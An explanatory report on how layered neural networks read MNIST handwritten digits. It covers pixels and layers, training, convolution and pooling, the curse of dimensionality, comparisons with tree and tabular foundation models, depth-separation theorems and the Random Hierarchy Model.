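# How layered neural networks read handwriting, and how far what they learn can be explained and verified

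## Pixels, layers and features

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of simple steps called layers, and outputs another list. A network with several layers is a deep network, and deep learning means finding good values for the adjustable numbers from examples instead of setting them by hand. Handwritten digits have been the standard teaching example since the 1990s. The input is a small scanned image, and the output is ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. The example is small enough to count every number in it, but what the network has learned about the shapes of digits is still an open question.

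### From paper to 784 numbers

Most work on digits uses MNIST, a public set of 70,000 images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE* how they built it from two collections of NIST, the US standards agency. Census Bureau employees wrote one collection, and high-school students wrote the other, which is messier and harder to read. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, so a bad test result might have reflected only the change of writers. LeCun and his colleagues mixed the two collections to make a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000. Each set has about half its images from either group, and no writer appears in both sets. A test score on MNIST therefore measures how well a program reads digits by people whose writing was not in the training set.

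The scans began as squares of 128 by 128 pixels, each pixel either black or white. The makers shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which introduced the greys. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost procedure and found that the code shaded each new pixel according to how much of it the old inked pixels covered, so a half-covered pixel became mid-grey. The makers then placed the digit's centre of mass at the middle of a frame of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (blank paper) to 255 (full ink), which most programs divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1.

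Yadav and Bottou also traced the images back to their writers. The students wrote the first 5,001 test images, and only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The database's own page wrongly lists the employees' cleaner digits first. A rounding error also leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre.

Before a simple network can use an image, a program lays its 28 rows end to end to make a list of 784 numbers. The University of Washington course lesson *Neural Networks* shows the result as a table of 70,000 rows, with columns named pixel1 to pixel784. In a table of houses, the floor area column means the same thing in every row, so a person could write a sensible rule about it. The column pixel407 holds the darkness of a spot just off the centre of the frame, but ink there may belong to the stem of a 1, the waist of an 8 or the crossbar of a 4. Placing the pen slightly differently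 also changes the pixel's value without changing the digit.

Data like these, and sound samples too, are called unstructured input because their individual numbers have no fixed meaning. The name is a little unfortunate, since images have plenty of structure in how their pixels relate to one another. The half-pixel error shows how fragile the individual columns are. Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images, which are all slightly off centre.

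### What a layer computes

A layer takes a list of numbers x and computes a new list h by the formula

h = f(Wx + b).

Each number in h is a unit, also called a neuron. To compute one unit, the layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and applies the function f to the total. For the i-th unit of a first layer that is

hᵢ = f(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢ,₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + bᵢ).

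W is the grid of all the weights, with a row for each unit and a column for each input, and b is the list of biases.

3Blue1Brown's online lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* shows how a weighted sum can detect a shape. A unit that responds to a short horizontal edge at one place in the image can have positive weights along a short row of pixels, negative weights just above and below, and zero weights everywhere else. The sum is then largest when the row holds ink and the pixels just above and below it are blank. Without the negative weights, a big blob of ink covering the row would produce the same sum as the edge. The bias sets the threshold, so with a bias of −10, the weighted sum has to pass 10 before the unit's output becomes substantial.

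Today f is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Older networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any total to between 0 and 1. Its curve is almost flat at both ends, so a small change to a weight may hardly alter the output, which slows training. In their review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) report that networks with many layers typically learn much faster with ReLU.

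3Blue1Brown's example network has 784 inputs, two layers of 16 units and a last layer of ten (784-16-16-10). It is fully connected, meaning that each unit after the input layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The two middle layers are called hidden, meaning that they are neither input nor output. There are 784 × 16 = 12,544 weights into the first hidden layer, 16 × 16 = 256 into the second and 16 × 10 = 160 into the output layer, or 12,960 in all. Each of the 42 units after the input layer also has a bias, for a total of 13,002 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

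The function f looks like a minor detail of all this, but depth would be worthless without it. Take two layers with no f between them. The first gives W₁x + b₁, and the next turns that into

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The right-hand side is again one grid of weights times x, plus one list of biases. *Neural Networks*, a set of course notes from the engineering school ESIEE, concludes that the two-layer version has more parameters but can't represent anything new. The same is true for any number of layers. Without its nonlinear steps, the 784-16-16-10 network would reduce to ten weighted sums of the raw pixels, plus biases, which needs only 7,850 parameters. A ReLU between the layers prevents this. For example, with a single input x, two units can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the next layer can add them to get the absolute value of x, which no single weighted sum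 of x can produce.

The numbers a layer produces for an image are that layer's representation of the image. The 16 numbers in the first hidden layer are one representation of a scanned 3, and the 784 pixels are another. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or combination of units responds to, such as an edge at a certain place, a loop near the top, or something that has no name.

The network has ten output units, one for each digit, although four units, each read as on or off, could label sixteen classes. In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen justifies the choice empirically, since the network learns better with ten units than with four. His guess at the reason is that hidden units may respond to pieces of digits. Four curved pieces together would then be good evidence for a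 0, but no piece of a digit has much to do with whether its binary code begins with a 1. He calls this a heuristic and adds that nothing forces the network to work this way.

### Training

The 13,002 numbers start out more or less random, and a training procedure improves them using images whose correct labels are known. For a picture of a 6, the wanted output is 1 for the unit that stands for 6 and 0 for the other nine. A cost function measures how far the ten actual scores are from the wanted ones. In Nielsen's chapter, the cost is the sum of the squared differences, averaged over the training images. Squared error is more useful for training than a count of wrong answers because it changes slightly with every small change to a weight, while the count usually stays the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

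Gradient descent uses this to work out, for each weight and bias, how fast the cost would rise or fall as that number increased. The full list of these rates is the gradient. The method then shifts every number a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. In practice it estimates the gradient from a small batch of images at a time, which is noisier but takes far less computation. This version is called stochastic gradient descent. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling MNIST before training, because they found that half of the images in a run of consecutive training examples probably come from one writer.

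Computing the gradient is the hard part. Backpropagation does it in one sweep from the output to the input, whereas nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would take 13,002 runs for a single step. The sweep starts at the output because the effect of each score on the cost is easy to calculate there. A hidden unit affects the cost only through the units it feeds, so the rate at which the cost changes with that unit is a weighted sum of the rates for those units, which have already been calculated. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied without repeating any calculation. Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s.

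A trained network is tested on images it has not seen before. Researchers have used the same 10,000 MNIST test images for a quarter-century, and they may have tuned their programs to those images. MNIST's makers originally prepared 60,000 test images but left 50,000 unreleased. When Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the missing ones, a small network that got 0.82% of the official test images wrong got 1.08% of the rebuilt ones wrong. Published error rates are therefore somewhat too low, though the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same.

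The cost function measures only how far the ten scores are from the labels, so training doesn't favor hidden units that respond to edges or loops unless those responses help bring the scores closer to the labels.

### Convolution and pooling

A fully connected network also has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If the 784 pixels were shuffled in the same way for every image, the network would train just as well, but a person could no longer read the digits. A convolutional network has this information built into its design. Each unit receives only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share weights. Course notes from the University of Pisa describe a convolutional unit as an ordinary neuron with few connections and shared parameters. Convolutional networks have read handwriting since a 1989 system for postal codes.

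For example, suppose a vertical stroke crosses a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so that each row reads 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1, 0.3. If the weights in each row are 0, −1, 1, 0, 0 and the bias is −2, each row contributes −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. The five rows add up to 3.5, the bias lowers this to 1.5, and ReLU leaves it at 1.5. If the window moves one pixel to the right, the rows begin 0.2, 0.9, 1. Each then contributes −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, and the total is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Moving the window one pixel to the left from the start also gives 0. So do solid ink and blank paper, because the two nonzero weights cancel and leave only the negative bias. These 25 weights respond to the left edge of a vertical stroke and to little else.

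A 5 by 5 window fits into a 28 by 28 image at 24 positions across and 24 down. Applying the same weights at every position produces a 24 by 24 grid of responses, called a feature map, which records where in the image a feature occurs. A layer normally has several maps, each with its own weights. In the deep learning chapter of Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen calculates that one map needs 25 weights and a bias, so twenty maps need 520 parameters, compared with 23,550 for a fully connected first layer of 30 units. He grants that the two are not strictly comparable. He also points out that sharing weights across positions helps less on MNIST than on ordinary photographs, because the dataset's makers had already centred the digits.

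Pooling, or subsampling, usually follows. In max-pooling, the common form, the network divides each feature map into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, which shrinks a 24 by 24 map to 12 by 12. If the 1.5 from the example shares a block with three zeros, the block becomes 1.5, regardless of where in the block the 1.5 was. The pooled map therefore records only the edge's rough position. This gives the representation a small amount of invariance, the property of staying the same when the input changes in a way that does not matter to the task.

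Stacking such layers enlarges a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, as lecture slides from Princeton University illustrate. On MNIST, a unit in the first feature map depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a unit after pooling depends on 6 by 6. Another convolution with a 5 by 5 window, over the pooled map, brings the receptive field to 14 by 14, half the width of the image.

### Edges, strokes, digits: the usual picture

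The usual account of what the layers do fits this design. In LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's classic statement of it, for photographs, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, a later one perhaps to parts of familiar objects, and the layers after that to whole objects. Textbooks show the same progression. A much-copied figure from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning*, reproduced in Hacettepe University's *Introduction to Deep Learning*, goes from pixels through edges, corners and contours to object parts and finally to "car", "person" or "animal". For digits, 3Blue1Brown proposes edges, then loops and long lines, then the digit itself.

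This hierarchy is a hypothesis, and the more careful authors present it as one. 3Blue1Brown calls it a hope and leaves open whether the trained network works that way. The follow-up, *Analyzing our neural network*, reports that the network in the lesson does not. The formula h = f(Wx + b) allows the hierarchy but doesn't require it. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer receives all 784 pixels and could respond to a pattern as large as the whole image. Convolution makes receptive fields grow from layer to layer, but a receptive field only sets an upper limit on the size of the pattern a unit can respond to. A unit that could respond to a whole loop may respond to just one corner of it.

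People often say that such networks work "from coarse to fine", which causes much confusion because the phrase can mean three separate things.

In the usual picture, units respond to larger and more complex patterns as one moves deeper into the network, from short edges to whole digits. This report calls this claim local-to-global order.

The phrase can also refer to the distinctions between classes. An early layer's representation might be enough to tell a 0 from a 1, while telling a 4 with a nearly closed top from a 9 might take several more layers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe hidden layers as distorting the input until a simple weighted sum can separate the categories, which allows some pairs to become separable sooner than others. The distinctions would then become finer with depth, regardless of how large the patterns are.

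Finally, coarse-to-fine order means only that a network learns broad distinctions earlier in training than subtle ones. A network might get the broad distinctions right after a few hundred steps and the subtle ones only after many thousands, with all its layers changing together throughout. Evidence for this order has to come from copies of the network saved during training, because a finished network's layers don't show when it learned each distinction.

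## Why handwriting is hard to model

Digits are hard to read for several separate reasons, and a method that overcomes one may not help with the others. One reason, already mentioned, is that no pixel has a meaning of its own. The others come from the writers, their pens and the placement of characters on the page.

### How digits vary

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained and tested an early convolutional network on 9,298 digits from postal codes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. Many people had written the digits, in many sizes and styles, with different pens and widely varying care. Scaling every digit to fit a standard box removes most of the variation in size, but not the variation in slant, thickness and form. A slant of 15 degrees moves the top of a 20-pixel stroke about five pixels sideways from its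 foot. A thick pen can fill in the upper loop of an 8. Some people put a bar through the stem of a 7, and stretching a 7 without the bar cannot turn it into one with it, because the bar is an extra stroke.

Different digits can also look almost the same. A few pixels of ink across the top of an open 4 make it look like a 9, and a 1 with a long upstroke is hard to tell from a 7. Two people's 4s can therefore differ in far more pixels than one person's 4 and 9 do.

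Most writing doesn't come as separate characters either. To read a postal code digit by digit, a program first has to cut the code into digits, a step called segmentation. Le Cun and colleagues point out that this would be fairly simple if every character were one connected piece of ink that touched no other character. But neighbouring digits run together, and some digits are written in separate pieces, especially 5s, whose top bar may not reach the body. A program that treats each connected piece as a character will separate the bar from the rest of the 5. Faulty segmentation caused about half of their network's wrong answers. The right place to cut often depends on which digits are there, and the program hasn't identified them yet. MNIST avoids the problem by supplying digits that are already separate, but programs that read whole pages can't avoid it.

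Some marks are ambiguous even when the segmentation is right. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge wrote THE CAT with the same shape, halfway between an H and an A, in the middle of both words. People read it as an H in the first word and an A in the second. An MNIST image has no neighbouring characters to settle such a case. Le Cun and colleagues found many ambiguous, unclassifiable and wrongly labelled digits in both their training and test sets, which they regard as normal for real data.

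### Why written rules fail

It is hard to program a digit reader the obvious way, by describing what each digit looks like. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explained why in the early 1980s by asking what makes a letter "A" an A. He was responding to Metafont, Donald Knuth's program for designing typefaces, which draws many versions of a letter by varying a set of numbers such as slant and stroke width. Hofstadter argued that no fixed set of such numbers could produce every possible A, because a designer can always draw a new one that people recognise at once but that differs from the others in a way the programmer never thought of.

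Suppose a programmer writes a rule that an A has two slanted strokes that meet at the top, with a bar between them. This rule excludes an A with a flat top. If the programmer loosens it so that the strokes need not meet, it also accepts an H with leaning sides.

A program might recognize an 8 by its two closed loops, but this rule fails if the writer lifts the pen a moment early and leaves a gap in one loop. A programmer can allow gaps of up to three pixels, but then some 3s whose ends curl back almost to the middle count as 8s. Every exception fixes some errors and introduces others. The rules also refer to strokes, loops and gaps, but each image is only 784 numbers, so the program first has to find the strokes. That takes further rules about how dark a pixel must be to count as ink, and those fail on faint or heavy writing.

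### A stroke moved by one pixel

A program can compare each new image with examples instead of using rules. The simplest way is to store one reference image, or template, for each digit and count the pixels that differ. Suppose every pixel is either ink or blank, and a 1 is a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. If the stroke moves one column to the right, 20 pixels lose their ink and 20 others gain it, so the two images differ in 40 pixels. A blank image differs from the original in only 20. A 7 with the same stem, plus a bar of eight pixels to the left at the top, differs in 8. By this measure, the 7 is closest to the original 1, followed by the blank image and then the shifted 1. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance gives the same order, because here it is the square root of these counts.

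The count doesn't measure how far the stroke has moved, either, since a move of ten columns also changes 40 pixels. Small moves matter less for thicker strokes. A stroke three pixels wide still changes 40 pixels when it moves one column, but it differs from a blank image in 60. A straight stroke is closer to a blank image than to the original stroke once it has moved sideways by more than half its width.

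Averaging many examples doesn't produce a better template. The average of 1s in different columns is a wide grey smear. There is also a limit on what any set of ten templates can do. The squared distance between an image x and a template t is

|x − t|² = |x|² − 2t·x + |t|²,

where t·x is the sum of the products of matching pixels. The term |x|² is the same for all ten templates, so the closest one is the one with the largest t·x − |t|²/2. That is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias. Ten templates are therefore a special case of the 7,850-parameter model that remains when a network loses its nonlinear steps. On the MNIST database's own page, a model of this form gets 12% of the test images wrong, even with trained weights.

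Nearest-neighbour matching keeps all 60,000 training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the closest few. This works much better, because the roughly 6,000 examples of each digit often include one whose strokes lie in nearly the same pixels. The same page lists its error rate as 5.0%. But a stored example helps only with digits that overlap it closely, so the collection needs examples of nearly every combination of slant, thickness, position and form. Reading a single digit also takes about 47 million pixel comparisons.

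Deskewing corrects slant by estimating how far the ink leans and sliding each row of pixels sideways until the digit is upright. It reduces the error rate of nearest-neighbour matching from 5.0% to 2.4%. It does not correct other variations in shape, such as a 4 with an open top or a stroke that bends in an unusual place.

Elastic distances go further by letting pixels match across small shifts. Suppose a pixel of the original 1 counts as matched if the other image has the same value in that position or one column to either side. The original now has no unmatched pixels when compared with the shifted 1, seven with the 7 and 20 with the blank image, which is the order a person would choose. The best elastic method on the MNIST page gets 0.52% wrong. The stretch needs a limit, though, because a 4 that can bend freely will match a 9. Both repairs work because a person decided in advance which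 changes don't matter and built the comparison to ignore them.

### The curse of dimensionality

More examples make nearest-neighbour matching better, but the improvement can be extremely slow. Suppose P examples lie scattered at random in a space of d dimensions, with one dimension for each number in an example. The typical distance δ from an example to its nearest neighbour then shrinks only as

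δ ∼ P^(−1/d).

In d dimensions, halving the distance between neighboring examples takes 2^d times as many examples. That is twice as many along a line and four times as many on a flat surface, but in 784 dimensions the factor is a number with 237 digits. The distance shrinks as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, P^(−1/784) is about 0.986, compared with 1 for a single image, so even that many examples would hardly be closer together. This problem, called the curse of dimensionality, matters because a program can safely guess an answer from the nearest examples only if they are close. Petrini (2023) explains in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* that the error in learning a function also falls only as P^(−1/d) if all one knows about the function is that it has no sudden jumps.

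Handwritten digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. If a program picks 784 grey values at random, the result looks like television static and almost never like a digit. Real digits vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant, width, thickness and the curve of each stroke. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the smallest number of variables that can describe it. In Petrini's example, points lie along a line in three-dimensional space, so one number is enough to locate each point.

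One can estimate d by measuring how fast δ shrinks as P grows and solving the formula for d. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) did this for MNIST and found a dimension of about 15. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, compared the distances from each image to several of its neighbours. Their estimate was 7 with three neighbours and rose to 13 with twenty. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites an estimate of 9 and another of at most 10, which came from a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it.

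These figures are uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 6,742 images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) report estimates between 13 and 31 for individual digits, and their own method gave higher values than the older ones. Two tests give their method some support. On spheres of known dimension, it gave the right values, while the older methods gave values that were too low. They also compressed digits to a set number of values and rebuilt them. The error was about 21% larger when they set that number to an older method's estimate than when they set it to their own, and raising it further brought no improvement. A single digit can't have a higher intrinsic dimension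 than the whole collection that contains it, so 31 for one digit and 13 for all of MNIST can't both be right. Petrini adds that all such estimates assume the data lie on a smooth surface with a fixed number of dimensions, which can't be confirmed from a finite set of images.

Still, nearly all the estimates are far below 784, and experimental evidence suggests that the number of examples a network needs depends on the lower number. Pope and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds, controlling how many of the generator's inputs could vary. A network needed more examples to tell the breeds apart when more inputs varied. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the number of varying inputs fixed, barely changed how many examples it needed.

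A low intrinsic dimension doesn't remove the problem, however. At 15 dimensions, halving the spacing between examples still takes about 33,000 times as many of them. Even with one dimension, examples that are neighbours on paper needn't be close in pixel space. The column alone gives the moving stroke's position, but any two positions differ in 40 pixels. For photographs, the shortage of examples is even greater. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) puts the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a large photo collection, at about 50. Covering that many dimensions would take more than 10²⁰ images, and ImageNet has about 10⁷. The paper attributes the success of deep networks to representations that become invariant to irrelevant detail.

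### When the columns have meanings

In an ordinary table, a single column can be informative on its own, and for years this favoured tree-based models over neural networks. A decision tree tests one column at a time, for instance whether a house has more than 100 square metres of floor, and bases its prediction on the results. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared trees with neural networks on 45 tables, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The trees performed better however much tuning each model received.

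In one of their experiments, they rotated the data, replacing the columns with random weighted mixtures of all the columns. Rotation loses no information and leaves the distances between rows unchanged, but a new column might be part age, part weight and part income. This reversed the ranking, and the networks beat the trees. Pixels are somewhat like the rotated columns, because the useful quantities are combinations of pixels. A tree has to build these combinations from many tests of single pixels, while a network's first layer computes weighted sums from the start.

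In 2025, trees were still a strong choice for tables. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, says they train quickly and handle abrupt changes, mixed data types and missing values well. Trees have since largely lost that lead. In *Introducing TabFM*, Google's announcement of its own model, Kong and Das (2026) already describe the dominance of trees as historical. TabFM is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained once on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

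*TabPFN-3* (2026), a developer's report from May, describes a model of this type that beat all others, including tuned trees, on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI, shows foundation models still ahead of tuned trees on the benchmark's public leaderboard of 16 November. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose contributors work for TabPFN's maker, tested 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models matched or beat the others on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional networks did better on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from the training rows. MNIST's test data is grouped in this way, since it comes from writers who are absent from the training data.

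Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, gave MNIST to TabPFN v3 as a table with one column for each of the 784 pixels. With 2,000 labelled examples of each digit, the model classified 98.6% of the test images correctly, although it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. It did better than boosted trees at every number of examples but worse than a small convolutional network, especially when examples were few. On colour photographs from 100 classes, with 100 examples of each, it got only 11.2% right. It had used only about half of the 12,288 pixel values, but compressing each photograph so that it could use them all raised accuracy by just two percentage points. Nakerst and colleagues conclude that the model lacks built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged in space. This weakness probably matters less on MNIST because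 its makers scaled and centred every digit, which gives each column a rough meaning, such as ink near the middle, that a column of photograph pixels doesn't have.

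## Mathematical results on what depth makes learnable

Nearest-neighbour matching, which has no layers, reads 95% of MNIST digits correctly, so most digits can be read without depth. The mathematical question is whether there are functions that a deep network can compute with a reasonable number of units, or learn from a reasonable number of examples, when a network with one hidden layer can't. Theorems about units are older and more complete, but they don't show how many examples a network needs.

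### One hidden layer is enough in principle

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the standard small example of a task that needs a hidden layer. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum with a threshold can't compute it, because no straight line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a hidden layer, one unit can compute whether at least one input is 1, another can compute whether at least one input is 0, and the output unit can output 1 when both are true.

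Mukherjee and Talukdar go from this example to much more general results in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). In 1989 Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1 as closely as one likes. Two other groups published similar theorems the same year. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that any continuous function f works in place of the sigmoid unless it is a polynomial. These results are called universal approximation theorems.

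The reason such a theorem holds is easy to see with one input. Suppose each hidden unit is a step that switches from 0 to 1 at some point. Adding up steps of different heights gives a staircase, and a staircase with enough steps can follow any continuous curve closely. If the curve never rises or falls faster than 5 units of height per unit of length, 500 steps are enough to keep the error within 0.01 on the interval from 0 to 1.

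With more inputs, the curse of dimensionality applies again, this time to the number of units instead of the number of examples. The same idea now involves dividing the input space into small cubes of side δ, which takes on the order of (1/δ)^d units for d inputs. With ten divisions per input, that is about 100 units for two inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

### Functions that need depth

For some functions, extra layers reduce the number of units enormously. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved this with functions that go up and down many times. The basic piece is a tent, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

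t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

Applying t to its own output gives two tents side by side, and each further application doubles the number of tents. After k applications the graph has 2^k straight pieces. Twenty applications take 40 units in 20 layers and produce 1,048,576 pieces. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer can bend only once per unit, so such a network would need more than a million units to copy this function exactly.

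An approximate copy needs almost as many units as an exact one because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a straight piece of the shallow network's graph can't follow both the rising and falling sides of many tents. Telgarsky proved more generally that, for every k, a network with about k layers needs on the order of 2^k units to approximate certain networks with about k³ layers and a fixed number of units per layer.

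The sawtooth is an artificial function, and its teeth get exponentially steep. Eldan and Shamir avoided such steepness in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015). Their function has d inputs and depends mostly on the distance from the origin, oscillating as that distance grows. A first hidden layer can add up the squares of the inputs, and a second can compute the oscillation from the total. With one hidden layer, the number of units has to grow exponentially with d, but with two it only has to grow polynomially.

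Mathematicians know much less about whether a network with four hidden layers, say, can do anything that one with three can't. In July 2026, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* reported that strong separations between two fixed depths were known mainly for one hidden layer against two. At that time, nobody knew whether two hidden layers could compute the largest of six numbers exactly. A month later, *Every Layer Counts* announced an exponential hierarchy that extends beyond the comparison of one hidden layer with two.

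None of these functions looks much like a rule for reading digits. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, studied a more plausible kind, compositional functions, which combine a few inputs at a time. With eight inputs, an example is

f = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) ).

Each of the seven small functions has only two inputs. A deep network of the same shape can approximate them one by one, so its size depends on how hard two-input functions are to approximate, however many inputs there are in total. If the functions have r continuous derivatives and the permitted error is ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/r) units for a general function of n inputs, while the deep network needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/r) units for a compositional one. Leaving out constant factors, with r = 2 and ε = 0.1, a function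 of eight inputs takes 10,000 units in the first case and 70 in the second. For 1,024 inputs, the figures are 10⁵¹² and 10,230.

The comparison is slightly unfair to shallow networks because the larger number is the best possible for the hardest functions with r derivatives, most of which aren't compositional. Poggio and colleagues assume that compositional functions are about as hard for a shallow network, which can't use their structure, and they support this with particular examples. They also show that a convolutional network's exponential advantage comes from its small windows and doesn't require sharing weights between positions. The network's connections need only include those of the function's tree.

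### Why a small network can still be unlearnable

All these theorems are about networks with weights chosen by hand. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes Telgarsky's result as "an approximation lower bound, not an optimization theorem". A network that could represent the right function may still need far too many examples to learn it, or gradient descent may never find the right weights.

Parity, which extends XOR to more inputs, shows the difference. The parity of eight inputs is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It is a compositional function of the form above, with XOR in all seven places, so a small deep network can compute it. But if the inputs are random, knowing any seven of them still leaves the label equally likely to be 0 or 1. A first layer that computes the right XORs is no more correlated with the label than one that computes something useless, so gradient descent has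 almost no signal for adjusting that layer. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods can't learn parity efficiently.

So a function can have a perfect hierarchy and still be unlearnable in practice. The other properties it needs to be learnable are easiest to study with artificial data whose hierarchy is fully known.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues built such data with their Random Hierarchy Model. Each class label can produce any of m different groups of s high-level features. Each of those features can produce any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The lowest-level features are the input, which therefore has d = s^L symbols. The network is trained to predict the label from these symbols, without being given the features in between.

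For example, a class might produce the pair pq. The feature p might produce ab or cc, and q might produce ba or ac. The input is then abba, abac, ccba or ccac. The pairs ab and cc are synonyms, since both stand for p and exchanging them never changes the label. If digits worked this way, the class might be 7, p its top bar, and ab and cc two ways of drawing that bar. The model's symbols have no such meaning. A program draws all the rules at random before generating any data, then keeps them fixed. No group of symbols can come from two different features, so the input always determines the label.

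Suppose there are ten classes (n_c = 10), four versions at each step (m = 4), groups of two (s = 2), three levels (L = 3) and ten possible symbols at each level (v = 10). An input has d = 2³ = 8 symbols. Producing one takes one choice at the top, two at the next level and four at the bottom, or seven choices with four options each. The number of possible inputs is

n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)) = 10 × 4⁷ = 163,840.

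Cagnetta and colleagues found that fully connected networks with one hidden layer needed a number of training examples proportional to this total. A shallow network thus has to be trained on a sizeable share of everything it could ever meet. Deep networks needed only about

n_c m^L = 10 × 4³ = 640.

The total grows exponentially with the length of the input, and the second number grows only as a power of it.

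The law for shallow networks has weaker evidence than the law for deep ones. The shallow experiments used only two levels and groups of two, with rules that made every possible string of symbols a valid input, so applying the law to three levels and m = 4 is an extrapolation. The test for shallow networks was also easier, because their error had to fall only to 70% of the error from guessing, while the error of deep networks had to fall to 10% of it. With ten classes, those are error rates of 63% and 9%, so the real gap between shallow and deep networks is probably larger than the two formulas suggest.

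The figure of 640 examples is for convolutional networks whose windows match the groups in the data. Deep fully connected networks also learned the task, but they needed about s^L times as many examples. In the case above, s^L is 8, which gives about 5,000 examples.

### Where the smaller number comes from

A network can find synonyms by counting how often each pair of symbols occurs with each class. The rules choose between ab and cc at random, so both occur equally often with any given class. Pairs that stand for different features usually don't, because random rules make some pairs more common in some classes. Once a network treats synonyms such as ab and cc as the same, an input of eight symbols is in effect reduced to four. Repeating this at the next level leaves two symbols, which determine the label.

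The question is how many examples make these differences visible. In the worked example, 40 different pairs can occur at the bottom (mv, with ten features and four versions of each). A class reaches a given position through three choices of four options, which makes m^L = 64 routes to 40 pairs, or 1.6 routes per pair on average. The relative differences between pairs are then roughly 1/√1.6, or in general

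1/√(m^L / mv).

A training set of P examples has on average P/(n_c m v) examples that combine a given class with a given pair. The relative error from random sampling is therefore about

1/√(P / (n_c m v)).

The differences become visible when they are at least as large as the sampling error. The two expressions are equal when P = n_c m^L, exactly the number from the experiments.

The argument assumes that m is large. In the example, 640 training images would give 1.6 examples for each combination of class and pair, which is too few for reliable averages. The figure of 640 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

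Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified case, a single step of gradient descent. In that case, counting over all positions at once doesn't reduce the number of training examples needed, because averaging over positions weakens the differences and the sampling error by the same factor. Small windows therefore matter more than shared weights, as in Poggio and Mhaskar's theorems.

### Measuring what a layer ignores

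To check whether trained networks really merge synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues measured what they call synonymic sensitivity. They take an input x and make a copy x′ in which every group at one level is replaced by a randomly chosen synonym. If h(x) is the representation in some layer, the sensitivity is

S = average of |h(x) − h(x′)|² / average of |h(x) − h(y)|²,

where y is an unrelated input. A value near 1 means that exchanging synonyms changes the representation as much as replacing the whole input. A value near 0 means that the layer no longer distinguishes the synonyms, so its representation is invariant to the exchange.

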